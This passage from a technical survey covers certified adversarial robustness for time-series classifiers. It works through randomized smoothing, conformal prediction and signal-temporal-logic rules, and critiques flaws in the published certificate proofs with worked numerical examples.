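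Ferfoglia and colleagues describe ρ_τ as a similarity whose locality depends on ε. But the printed formula grows with distance, and ε divides every match by the same number. STELLE standardises the matches, which removes any common factor, so ε would have no effect on the label. A function that decays with distance, such as exp(−‖ξ − τ‖²/ε), would fit the description better.

The training loss contains the term λ_ε·(e^ε + e^(−ε)), which is meant to discourage extreme values of ε, but when ε is positive it discourages only large ones. The bracket is 2.0001 at ε = 0.01, close to its minimum of 2, and about 148 at ε = 5. If the learned number were the logarithm of the scale, the term would penalise very small and very large scales alike. The strength λ_ε is also trainable, so without some constraint the optimiser can lower the loss by reducing λ_ε. The term contains neither a perturbed recording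 nor a gradient with respect to the readings, so it does not limit the effect of an attack.

The threshold shift comes after training and changes the rules that explain a prediction, not the prediction itself. It has four steps:

1. Compute the rule's STL robustness for the recording to be explained and for training recordings from the other classes.
2. If more of the other values lie above the recording's value than below it, negate the rule, which reverses all the signs.
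3. Find the other-class value that is closest below the recording's value.
4. Shift the rule's thresholds so that the midpoint between these two values becomes zero.

Under the rule "the heart rate never exceeds 120", an explained recording with a peak of 112 has a robustness of 8, and recordings from another class with peaks of 116, 130 and 140 have values of 4, −10 and −20. The midpoint of 8 and 4 is 6, so the limit moves down by 6 to 114 and the values become 2, −2, −16 and −26. The rule now separates the classes, but the certified radius of the explained recording has fallen from 8 beats per minute to 2. Without the 116 recording, the limit would instead rise to 121 and the radius would grow to 9. For a single rule, the shift gives the closest recording from each class the same margin.

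Ferfoglia and colleagues justify the step with a proposition that shifting all thresholds by a constant shifts the robustness by the same constant. This fails when a rule mixes plain and negated conditions. For example, under the rule "at most 120 and not at most 60", lowering both limits by 5 reduces the robustness of a steady rate of 100 from 20 to 15, but raises that of a steady rate of 70 from 10 to 15. To change the robustness by the same amount in both cases, the threshold in the negated condition must shift in the opposite direction.

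If the rules made the predictions, their STL robustness would certify each label, but the class-level rules are too weak for this. On the three data sets where Ferfoglia and colleagues measured it, the rules recognised between 50% and 75% of a class's recordings, although they rarely accepted recordings from other classes. The experiments measured accuracy, the quality and length of explanations, and computing time, but didn't test any attacks. STELLE averaged 64% accuracy on ten UEA data sets, compared with 72% for one form of nearest-neighbour DTW, but that gap comes from making the classifier interpretable, not from making it adversarially robust.

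#### Smooth hidden states

Recurrent networks keep a hidden state h_t, a list of numbers that they update at every time step. Sai (2026), in *A Representation-Consistent Gated Recurrent Framework for Robust Medical Time-Series Classification*, adds λ times the following penalty to the classification loss, to discourage abrupt changes in this state:

L_rc = (1/(T − 1))·Σ ‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖², summed from t = 2 to T

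Sai's claim that every step is then at most √(L_rc/λ) follows only if λ is at most 1/(T − 1). By definition, the squared steps sum to (T − 1)·L_rc, so a single step can be as large as √((T − 1)·L_rc).

The claimed limit fails, for example, with 200 time steps and λ = 0.1, the largest value that Sai tried. If the state stays constant except for one jump of size 1, L_rc is 1/199, or about 0.005, and the claimed limit is 0.22, less than a quarter of the jump. A valid bound that contains λ uses the total loss L instead. The classification loss is never negative, so L_rc is at most L/λ, and no step exceeds √((T − 1)·L/λ).

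Even a correct bound on the steps would not limit the effect of an attack. A step is the change in state between neighbouring times in one recording, while the effect of an attack is the difference in state between the original and altered recordings at the same time. Suppose a network sets its state to tanh(100·x₁), where x₁ is the first reading, and never changes it. Then L_rc is zero, but raising x₁ from 0 to 0.01 moves the state from 0 to 0.76 for the whole recording.

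On MIT-BIH, the penalty raised the accuracy of a gated recurrent unit, a common type of recurrent network, from 92.1% to 94.1%. Sai says the penalty is particularly helpful in noisy conditions, but the reported scores include no separate test with added noise and no test under attack. The scores support the method as a way to improve ordinary accuracy on this data set.

### The cost in clean accuracy

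Robust training often lowers accuracy on unaltered recordings, and the two linear classifiers show why. Suppose a second series from the same class is (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The original weights (1.0, −2.0, 0.5, 1.5) give it a logit margin of 0.30, so they classify both series correctly. But at a budget of 0.1, an attacker can lower each margin by 0.5 and change both predicted labels. The weights (1.0, 0, 0.5, 0) ignore the second and fourth readings, which were useful but easy to manipulate. They keep the first series correct under attack, but give the second a margin of −0.05, which is wrong even without an attack. Clean accuracy therefore falls from two out of two to one out of two, while accuracy under attack rises from zero to one out of two.

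Khan and colleagues measured how their penalty affected clean accuracy on three image data sets, including Imagenette, a small set of photographs. They tested three kinds of final classifier on top of the same embedding network. Each cell gives clean accuracy in per cent, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Final classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 98.2 → 98.4 | 79.0 → 76.3 | 73.2 → 65.2 |
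| Support vector machine | 98.3 → 98.5 | 78.8 → 76.8 | 78.1 → 68.4 |
| Prototypes | 97.8 → 98.1 | 79.2 → 76.5 | 76.4 → 67.2 |

Longer training may recover some of the accuracy lost on Imagenette, because the networks with the penalty learned more slowly and all the networks trained for 50 epochs. For adversarial training, Khan and colleagues cite TRADES, a 2019 method whose loss function includes a weight for balancing clean accuracy against robustness. On CIFAR-10, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under PGD attack.

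Results were more favourable on the ECG dataset CPSC2018, where both the noise-to-signal penalty and adversarial training with a budget of 0.01 raised clean accuracy from about 80% to about 83%. Ma and Liang attribute the gain from adversarial training to the attacked recordings acting as extra training data, which is plausible with only 5,905 recordings to learn from. The gain amounts to about 14 of the 450 test recordings, so it is uncertain, but the test shows no sign of a large drop in clean accuracy.

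## Certified radii from random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, whereas limiting the spectral norm of every layer gives a certificate only for networks built from layers with known Lipschitz constants. A program adds random noise to many copies of a recording, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If a clear majority of the copies agree, a small perturbation cannot change that label, and a short formula converts the size of the majority into a certified l2 radius.

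### From votes to a radius

Let f be the original classifier, called the base classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise that shifts each reading independently with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g gives a recording x the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Write p_A for the probability of the most likely class A, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up B. Two earlier groups had proved that g keeps its label within some radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that these two probabilities can support:

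R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. The derivation has five steps:

1. An attacker shifts x by δ, so the noisy copies now centre on x + δ. Copies on the side towards δ become more likely, and copies on the opposite side become less likely.
2. Many base classifiers give label A with probability p_A around x. The one that loses most from the shift gives A to exactly those copies whose likelihood falls most, so its boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. The proof of this step resembles the Neyman-Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing.
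3. For that classifier, only the noise in the direction of δ matters, and this is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The shift moves the input towards it by ‖δ‖₂, so the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). For any other base classifier it stays at least this high.
4. By the same argument, the probability of B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ).
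5. A therefore stays ahead while Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives R.

The result is another Lipschitz-margin bound. If each class's score is Φ⁻¹ of its probability, every score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, regardless of f. The noise limits the slopes of the scores, as spectral norms do in a network.

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.125 × (1.645 + 1.645) = 0.41. An attacker can change one entry of the wrist recording by up to 0.41 without changing g's label. If the attacker changes all 1,200 entries equally, the limit is 0.41/√1200, or 0.012 per entry.

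For a two-class linear classifier, R equals the exact robustness margin. The four-reading classifier from the earlier sections has an l2 margin of 0.164. With σ = 0.25, about 74% of noisy copies keep the correct label, so the formula also gives 0.164. For other classifiers, g may be more robust than R indicates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified from the two probabilities alone.

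### The certificate belongs to the vote

The certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f. Suppose x is a single reading at 0, and f gives label A everywhere except between 0.10 and 0.11, where it gives B. An attacker can fool f by changing the reading by just over 0.10. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 moves the reading into that interval only 1.46% of the time, so g returns A with a certified radius of 0.545. A hospital that certifies g but runs f on its monitors to save time has no robustness guarantee.

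The theorem needs no assumptions about f, so it covers MiniRocket, whose features have no useful gradient, and nearest-neighbour DTW, which outputs only a label. The certified distance is still l2 in both cases. The theorem also handles window normalisation, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Adding the noise to the raw signal and treating normalisation as part of f gives a radius in raw units that doesn't shrink when a sensor's readings barely change. Channels with different units then need fixed scale factors, because the noise has the same σ for every reading.

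The base classifier must recognise noisy recordings, and the noise is much larger than the perturbations the certificate covers. For the wrist recording with σ = 0.25, the noise has an l2 norm of about 0.25 × √1200 = 8.7, which is 21 times the radius of 0.41. Following earlier work, Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy copies with their original labels. A larger σ allows a larger radius but makes recordings harder to recognise. In their 2019 tests on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, accuracy without an attack fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

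### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by sampling. The certification algorithm has four steps:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and select the most common class as A.
2. Classify a much larger number n of fresh copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for A. Using new copies matters because the votes that selected the winner tend to overstate its share.
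3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, which exceeds the true value with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues use α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, return A and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The last step replaces p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. This doesn't change the radius when there are two classes, but it can make the radius much smaller when there are more. If p_A = 0.6, p_B = 0.2 and σ = 0.25, the full formula gives a radius of 0.137, while the simplified one gives 0.063.

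Sampling error also reduces the radius. If 950 of 1,000 copies vote for A, the lower bound is about 0.925 and the radius is 0.36 instead of 0.41. With 95,000 votes of 100,000, the difference almost disappears.

Each certificate is wrong with probability at most α, so if α = 0.001, the expected number of wrong certificates among 1,000 windows is at most one. This probability comes from the noise that the program draws and does not depend on the attacker. If the estimate is right, the label stays the same for every perturbation within the radius.

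Predicting a label without a radius needs fewer copies. The program compares the top two classes and abstains if their counts are too close. With 100 votes split between two classes and α = 0.001, the winner needs at least 67. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can use a perturbation just inside the radius to make the vote so close that the program usually abstains, even though g's label has not changed. For a heart monitor, frequent abstentions could be as harmful as wrong labels.

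The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all n copies vote for A, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this cap for α = 0.001. The last two columns use σ = 0.25, and the final column also divides the cap by √1200 for the wrist recording.

| Noisy copies | Cap in units of σ | Cap at σ = 0.25 | Equal change to every reading |
|---|---|---|---|
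| 100 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 0.62 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 0.95 | 0.028 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 1.09 | 0.031 |

Going from 1,000 copies to a million takes a thousand times as much computation and raises the cap by only 77%. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a graphics card, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) aims to reduce the number of samples with a quantum algorithm.

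### Longer recordings

To cover the common attack budget of 0.1 per reading on the wrist recording, a certificate needs an l2 radius of 3.46. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ must be at least 0.91, which would make the noise almost as strong as the normalised signal. Every copy would still have to get the same label.

The formula for R doesn't contain the number of readings, but the radius per reading falls as the series gets longer unless σ can grow. Cohen and colleagues argue that σ can grow with resolution for images, because a high-resolution picture stays recognisable under stronger noise. The same is true of sampling rate. If a sensor samples four times as often, averaging each group of four neighbouring readings halves the noise, so the classifier can tolerate twice the σ. The l2 radius and the square root of the number of readings both double, so the radius per reading stays the same.

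This argument fails when the extra readings carry no information about the class. If the label depends on one short spike, making the flat part of the recording four times as long doesn't make the spike easier to detect in the noise. So σ has to stay the same, and the guarantee per reading halves.

Each radius covers only one window, even when the trajectory is longer. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) addresses this by guaranteeing a model's average performance over a whole stream. The guarantee does not weaken as the stream gets longer. The paper's experiments include human activity recognition.

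### Averaging over masks

The certified radius can grow without more noise if the classifier gives the same label to more of the noisy copies. A deep ensemble can do this by averaging the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting points. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) gets a similar effect from one network by hiding parts of the recording.

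During training, the program adds the noise and then applies a random mask that keeps each reading with probability 0.9 and sets the others to zero. For certification, it generates five masks once and reuses them for every recording. It applies each of the five masks separately to every noisy copy, averages the network's five outputs, and counts the highest-scoring class as one vote. One version hides scattered readings, and another hides continuous stretches.

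Dong and colleagues compared these methods on six univariate UCR data sets with three networks. The table shows the results for InceptionTime at σ = 0.4. Each cell gives the average certified radius, followed by accuracy without an attack.

| Data set and length | One network, no masks | Five networks | Scattered masks | Continuous masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration, 166 | 0.243, 59.5% | 0.361, 61.7% | 0.532, 58.5% | 0.540, 60.4% |
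| SyntheticControl, 60 | 0.902, 99.7% | 0.912, 99.7% | 0.808, 84.0% | 0.776, 91.0% |
| CBF, 128 | 0.979, 100% | 0.981, 100% | 0.978, 99.9% | 0.979, 100% |
| CricketX, 300 | 0.814, 83.1% | 0.862, 84.6% | 0.862, 84.4% | 0.874, 81.5% |
| CricketY, 300 | 0.776, 83.6% | 0.806, 82.8% | 0.795, 80.5% | 0.786, 80.5% |
| CricketZ, 300 | 0.825, 83.1% | 0.836, 84.6% | 0.840, 83.8% | 0.855, 83.8% |

The masks helped most on ChlorineConcentration, where they more than doubled the radius. On the three Cricket sets they did about as well as five networks, and on SyntheticControl they reduced both the radius and accuracy. On CBF, all four methods are too close to the cap for 1,000 copies to be compared. With LSTM-FCN, a partly recurrent network, the masks lowered accuracy on the Cricket sets by 2 to 8 percentage points at this noise level. Dong and colleagues think recurrent networks are more sensitive to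 missing readings.

#### Reading the average radius

The average radii can mislead because they appear to leave out misclassified series. On ChlorineConcentration at σ = 1.6, the single network had an average radius of 3.23 and an accuracy of 54.8%. The radius there is capped at 3.94, so if errors counted as zero, the average could be at most 2.16. A method can therefore raise its average radius while losing accuracy. On SyntheticControl at the same σ, scattered masks raised the average radius from 1.18 to 1.47, but accuracy fell from 98.7% to 45.0%.

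The large radii on ChlorineConcentration probably have a similar cause. At σ = 1.6, accuracy was between 53.7% and 55.1% for every method and network. A classifier that gave almost every series the same label could produce these accuracies and large radii, since a constant label doesn't change when the input is perturbed. Some ChlorineConcentration series from different classes also lie within 0.3 of each other, so a certified radius of 0.54 around one of them means g mislabels one of the pair. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only correct labels. Dong and colleagues' curves for ChlorineConcentration show that certified accuracy falls more slowly with the masks than without them as the radius grows.

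The reported radii also look too large for the stated settings. With 1,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote supports a radius of at most 0.246 at σ = 0.1, but the reported averages on CBF reach 0.248. The gap is wider under the formula that Dong and colleagues say they use, an older bound by Li and colleagues, which gives at most about 0.20 for the same vote. For the example with p_A = 0.95, it gives 0.33 instead of 0.41. Either the confidence was lower than stated or the program used more copies. All four methods presumably share the discrepancy, so it affects the absolute values more than the comparison between methods.

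#### Attacks and running cost

Dong and colleagues also attacked the classifiers with an l2 version of PGD. The table gives the percentage of series that the attack caused the classifier to misclassify, with smoothing at σ = 0.4.

| Data set and budget | No smoothing | One network, no masks | Five networks | Scattered masks | Continuous masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration, 0.25 | 98 | 55 | 35 | 24 | 26 |
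| ChlorineConcentration, 1.00 | 100 | 96 | 93 | 84 | 87 |
| CricketX, 0.25 | 22 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| CricketX, 1.00 | 67 | 32 | 25 | 33 | 39 |

Smoothing accounts for most of the improvement on CricketX, and masks add little or make the result worse. These budgets are small for series this long, since a budget of 1.00 allows a change of only 0.058 to each of CricketX's 300 readings.

Training with masks took no longer than training a single network, while the deep ensemble took about five times as long. Certification takes the same amount of computation for both, because each of the 1,000 votes requires five passes through a network. Ordinary smoothing needs one pass per vote, so it could use 5,000 noisy copies for the same computation. That would raise the largest radius it can certify from 2.46σ to 2.99σ, a gain of 21% on data sets such as CBF where the votes are almost unanimous. The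 experiments did not include this comparison.

#### The variance argument

Dong and colleagues explain the gain by looking at how much class A's lead over a rival varies between noisy copies. If the lead is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, A wins a vote with probability Φ(μ/s). Reducing s while keeping μ fixed increases p_A and therefore the radius. In a two-class problem, the radius is σμ/s.

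Averaging m outputs with the same variance and a correlation of ζ multiplies the variance by (1 + ζ(m − 1))/m. With five masks and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 0.84, so s falls by 8% and the radius grows by 9%. The proof also includes a further reduction by p², where p is the probability of keeping a reading, because hidden readings contribute no noise.

Several of the proof's assumptions are doubtful:

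- The proof assumes that masking doesn't change the average output, which is nearly true only if the masks hide very little. But then the five outputs are almost identical, ζ is close to 1, and averaging gains almost nothing.
- It treats the network as linear over the range of the noise. At σ = 0.4, the noise on a ChlorineConcentration series has an l2 norm of about 5.2, or 40% of the norm of the normalised series.
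- It includes variation between training runs in the variance. A certificate concerns one trained network, so p_A depends only on the noise.
- It assumes that the scores of different classes vary independently, although one network computes them all from the same noisy input.

A linear classifier shows the problem with the p² term. Suppose its lead is w·x, with no constant term. Averaged over very many masks, the lead under noise becomes p·w·(x + ε), so with p = 0.9 both its mean and its standard deviation shrink by 10%. Every vote stays the same, so the radius doesn't grow, contrary to the proof. Any benefit must come from the network's nonlinear behaviour or from training with masks.

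The certificates remain valid despite these gaps, because a network with five fixed masks is just another base classifier. On ChlorineConcentration, Dong and colleagues measured a narrower spread of leads with the masks. But the argument isn't enough to predict which data sets will benefit, and SyntheticControl did not benefit. Later research has adapted smoothing to DTW, which changes the perturbations that a certificate covers.

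### Sets of labels with a coverage guarantee

A certified radius does not show that the label is right. Conformal prediction instead returns every label whose score is at or below a calibrated cutoff, where a high score means a bad fit. In the earlier example with 99 calibration recordings, the cutoff was the 90th smallest score. If a new recording is exchangeable with those 99, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the returned set has at least a 90% chance of including the true label. This guarantee holds for any classifier, but a poor one produces large sets.

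The two guarantees differ in almost every respect:

| | Certified radius | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One label and a distance | A set of labels |
| Guarantee | No change within the distance alters the label | The set contains the true label with 90% probability |
| Source of the probability | Noise drawn for this recording | Choice of calibration and new recordings |
| Deliberate changes | All changes within the radius | None |

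Because conformal coverage is an average, every error can fall on one kind of recording, as long as the total stays below 10%.

Smoothing can extend conformal coverage to attacked inputs, as *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* showed for images and l2 attacks. Suppose a label's score lies between 0 and 1, and the program averages it over noisy copies of the input. By the Lipschitz result above, an attack of size r can change Φ⁻¹ of the averaged score by at most r/σ. If the cutoff is 0.90, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.1, raising the cutoff to Φ(1.28 + 0.4) = 0.954 keeps every true label the set would have contained without the attack, so coverage stays at 90% or more. The higher cutoff also admits more wrong labels, and *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes that the sets grow most when the certified bounds are loose.

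### Smoothing over realistic disturbances

Sensor faults are usually more regular than independent noise on every reading. In *Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations In Time Series Classification*, Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2024) generalise smoothing from added noise to arbitrary transformations and combine it with conformal prediction.

Adding random ramps to a series can help certify a classifier against slow sensor drift. Suppose drift adds a ramp to one channel, rising from zero to a height a over 200 readings. The program classifies many copies of the series, each with a random ramp added, and the ramp heights have a standard deviation of 0.25. The sum of the attacker's ramp and a random ramp is another ramp, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to the single number a. If 95% of the copies keep the label, the certificate covers every drift of up to 0.41.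 An ordinary l2 radius of 0.41 covers a drift of only 0.05, because the ramp changes almost every reading and all those changes count toward the l2 distance. The drift certificate also doesn't weaken as the series gets longer, but it covers only ramps.

The calculation works because two ramps combine into a single ramp. Stretching a recording in time is harder to certify, because resampling it twice with interpolation usually gives slightly different readings from resampling it once, and the certificate has to account for this interpolation error.

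Franco and colleagues tested their method on an automotive time series classifier under disturbances of several types and strengths. They report that the method was consistently more robust than standard conformal prediction while keeping high accuracy. They also bound performance on new domains by calibrating on changes of configuration within the training data. This bound is useful only if those changes resemble the ones that occur on the road.

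### Conformal prediction with written rules

The difference between coverage and robustness is easiest to see in classifiers built from STL rules. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, learn one STL rule for each class. A recording should satisfy the rule of its own class and violate all the others. For each candidate class, the loss adds up the amounts by which the recording's robustness values have the wrong sign, and the classifier selects the class with the smallest loss.

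Suppose a ship's path has robustness 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 under the rules of three classes. For class 1, only the third value has the wrong sign, so the loss is 0.1. The loss is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 for class 2 and 0.3 for class 3, so the classifier selects class 1. Conformal prediction uses these losses as its scores, so a cutoff of 0.15 returns only class 1 and a cutoff of 0.35 returns classes 1 and 3.

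With one cutoff for all classes, coverage for some classes was far below the average. Wang and colleagues therefore calibrated a separate cutoff for each class, using only that class's calibration recordings. The table gives coverage for the worst-covered class at a 90% target.

| Data set | Classes | One shared cutoff | One cutoff per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship paths | 3 | 79.4% | About 92% |
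| Synthetic paths | 7 | 46.0% | 87.2% |
| Robot arm movements | 12 | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The last two values are still below 90%. The guarantee allows this because it averages over possible calibration sets, and each experiment used only one. The robot data has 456 calibration recordings, or 38 per class on average, so its cutoffs are imprecise. On this data, the average set size grew from 1.13 to 1.25 labels. At a 90% target, a class with fewer than nine calibration recordings has an infinite cutoff, so its label appears in every set.

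Coverage also depends on the new recordings resembling the calibration data. In earlier work on two-class rules, Wang and colleagues correct for changed operating conditions by giving more weight to calibration recordings that resemble the new data. The guarantee requires the exact ratio between the probability densities of the new and calibration data, but the program estimates this ratio from distances between neighbouring recordings and limits extreme values, so the stated coverage is only approximate. Weighting also doesn't protect against an attacker, because the attacker chooses the change after seeing the cutoff.

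The same rules can provide a certified radius without noise. When each class has one rule, the loss of class j minus the loss of class c equals the robustness of c's rule minus that of j's rule. The classifier therefore selects the class whose rule has the highest robustness, even if that value is negative. This explains why, on the robot data, the classifier labelled 71% of the "rotate" test recordings correctly even though none of them satisfied the rule for that class.

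Each predicate compares one reading with a fixed threshold, so the bound on STL robustness holds with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The selected class keeps its lead if every reading changes by less than half the gap between the two highest values. For the ship's path, the gap is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the certified l-infinity radius is 0.1, or a tenth of each channel's range after scaling. The certificate requires exact robustness values instead of the smooth approximations used in training. With exact values, accuracy rises from 96.0% to 98.0% on the ship paths, but falls from 99.5% to 96.4% on the synthetic paths and from 89.5% to 87.1% on the robot data.

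## Certificates for statistical features and time warping

An l2 certificate from randomized smoothing does not cover many of the series that the attacks TSA-STAT and DTW-AR produce. Two papers extend smoothing to the measures these attacks use, summary statistics and DTW, but both papers' formulas for the certified distance can return a value that is too large. The objections below come from checking the proofs, not from a published critique. Both certificates can be repaired, but the repaired versions guarantee much less.

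### Two noises that differ only in their mean

Belkhouja and Doppa look for a number δ such that a classifier's label stays the same whenever the mean of each channel moves by at most δ. Their program makes two sets of noisy copies of a recording. The noise in both sets is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, but its mean is zero in one set and μ_P, which has one value per channel, in the other. Classifying the copies gives two lists of class probabilities, one for each set.

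The proof compares these lists using the Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, the divergence of a list p from a list q is

D_α(p‖q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σᵢ pᵢ^α · qᵢ^(1−α)

It is zero when the lists are equal. With α = 2, the divergence of (0.95, 0.05) from (0.5, 0.5) is ln(1.81), or 0.59. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used this measure to certify l2 distances. For a single number with noise of variance v, their argument has four steps:

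1. If the means of two noises differ by μ, the divergence between the noises is αμ²/(2v). It is small when the shift is small relative to the noise.
2. Classifying the copies cannot increase the divergence, because a label contains no more information than the copy it came from.
3. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two largest class probabilities under one noise. If the other noise has a different most likely class, the divergence is at least B_α = −ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2·((p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α))/2)^(1/(1−α))).
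4. If αμ²/(2v) is below B_α for some α, both noises therefore have the same most likely class.

With v = 0.1, p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.05, the best α is about 1.45, and the argument covers any shift up to 0.42.

Theorem 2 of the TSA-STAT paper extends this to several channels. It states that both noises have the same most likely class if

(largest entry of μ_P)² ≤ max over α of 2·B_α / (α·Σ^(S))

where Σ^(S) is the sum of all the entries of Σ. Algorithm 2 turns the theorem into a procedure:

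1. Draw both noises many times, and count the labels of the noisy copies.
2. If the two sets of copies have different winners, decline to certify.
3. If every copy with shifted noise gets the same label, return the largest entry of μ_P as δ.
4. Otherwise, insert the label frequencies into the formula and return the result as δ.

### Reported results

The main experiment used 1,000 draws, a preset mean of 0.01 and a covariance matrix with 0.1 on the diagonal. On the activity data set WISDM, accuracy at δ = 0 was 83%, and about 28% of the test inputs had a bound of at least 1. On HAPT, the other activity data set, training on TSA-STAT's altered series raised the curve by 20% at δ = 0 and by 10% at δ = 1. Belkhouja and Doppa report that, on most data sets, TSA-STAT training gave a higher curve than training on Gaussian noise.

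The value at δ = 0 requires no margin, so part of the gain on HAPT comes from the trained network labeling more noisy recordings correctly, not from its labels withstanding larger changes.

### A misplaced covariance matrix

The bound of Li and colleagues has the variance in the numerator, so stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same votes. The divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance is (α/2)·μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, but the proof of Theorem 2 uses Σ instead of Σ⁻¹, which puts the variance in the denominator. Σ and Σ⁻¹ are equal when the noise is uncorrelated with a variance of 1, but with a variance of 0.1, the printed bound is ten times too large.

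A one-channel example contradicts the theorem. Suppose the noise adds one random offset, with variance 0.1, to the whole channel, and the classifier outputs A whenever the channel's mean is above zero. If the means of the noisy copies are centred on 0.52, 95% of the copies get label A. The printed formula then gives a bound of 4.2, but shifting the centre down by 0.6 puts it below zero, so most copies get the other label.

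The next table shows Algorithm 2 applied to three channels with uncorrelated noise of variance 0.1 and a preset mean of 0.01. All votes that are not for the winning class go to one other class. The last column uses the inverse covariance and assumes that each noisy copy has one random offset per channel.

| Votes for the winner, out of 1,000 | δ from Algorithm 2 | δ with the inverse covariance |
|---|---|---|
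| 760 | 1.03 | 0.10 |
| 950 | 2.43 | 0.24 |
| 999 | 4.70 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | No finite value without a confidence bound |

A single dissenting vote raises the output from 0.01 to 4.70. With a preset mean of 0.01, a bound of 1 or more can only come from step 4, so each WISDM recording in that 28% had at least one noisy copy with a different label. The recordings with unanimous votes all received 0.01. The experiments used random covariance matrices, so the other values in the table are only a guide to the reported ones.

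Random matrices cause a further problem, because the proof replaces μᵀΣμ with the sum of Σ's entries times the largest squared mean. This upper bound holds if no entry of Σ is negative. But for two channels with variance 1, covariance −0.9, and means of 1 and −1, the supposed bound is 0.2, while μᵀΣμ is 3.8.

The misplaced variance also offers a simpler explanation for why the certified curves fall faster when the noise is stronger. The printed formula lowers δ as the variance grows, even if every vote stays the same. Belkhouja and Doppa concluded from the faster fall that inputs are unstable under strong noise.

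Algorithm 2 also uses raw frequencies for p₁ and p₂, so it has no stated probability of error. Li and colleagues instead use the ends of 95% confidence intervals. With 1,000 draws, a frequency of 76% is typically off by one or two percentage points, which matters much less than a factor of ten.

### The claim about every altered series

Correcting the covariance doesn't rescue the paper's main claim, which is that the classifier gives X′ the same label as X for every altered series X′ whose channel means differ from those of X by at most δ. Consider a classifier that outputs "rising" if the second half of a series has the higher mean and "falling" otherwise. Apply it to a series of 200 readings that are all 0.5 in the first half and −0.5 in the second:

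1. The original label is "falling". Adding a constant moves both halves equally, so the label does not depend on μ_P.
2. Even if the program draws new noise of variance 0.1 at every time step, the difference between the two halves is 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.045. In practice, every copy gets the label "falling".
3. Algorithm 2 therefore returns the preset mean, whatever it is. If the user enters 100, the certified δ is 100.
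4. An attacker lowers the first half by 1 and raises the second half by 1. The label changes to "rising", but the mean is zero before and after.

The attack only reorders the readings, so TSA-STAT's other features stay the same too. The example therefore also contradicts a broader version of the claim, in which δ limits the total change in all the features.

The proof has an error in the step from noise distributions to time series. It compares two noise distributions that differ by a constant in each channel, but a series with the same mean as X can differ from X in many other ways. The claim is also about the original classifier, whereas Li and colleagues certify the noisy classifier, because the votes only measure behaviour on noisy copies.

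Belkhouja and Doppa published a summary of the paper in 2023, which repeats both the guarantee and the formula unchanged.

### The other features

According to Lemma 2, a bound on the mean gives bounds on the other features. For skewness, the proof differentiates the average of (xᵢ − μ)³ with respect to μ while holding the readings xᵢ fixed. The derivative is never zero, so the proof takes the value at μ = δ as the maximum. But μ is the mean of the readings, so it cannot change while they stay fixed. If every reading rises by δ, the mean also rises by δ and the skewness stays the same.

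The proof for kurtosis has the same flaw, and the derivative of kurtosis can also be zero, as it is for the readings −1, 0 and 1. More importantly, the lemma gives no certified radius for any of these features, because it calculates how large a feature might become, not how far it can move before the label changes.

### A valid certificate for constant offsets

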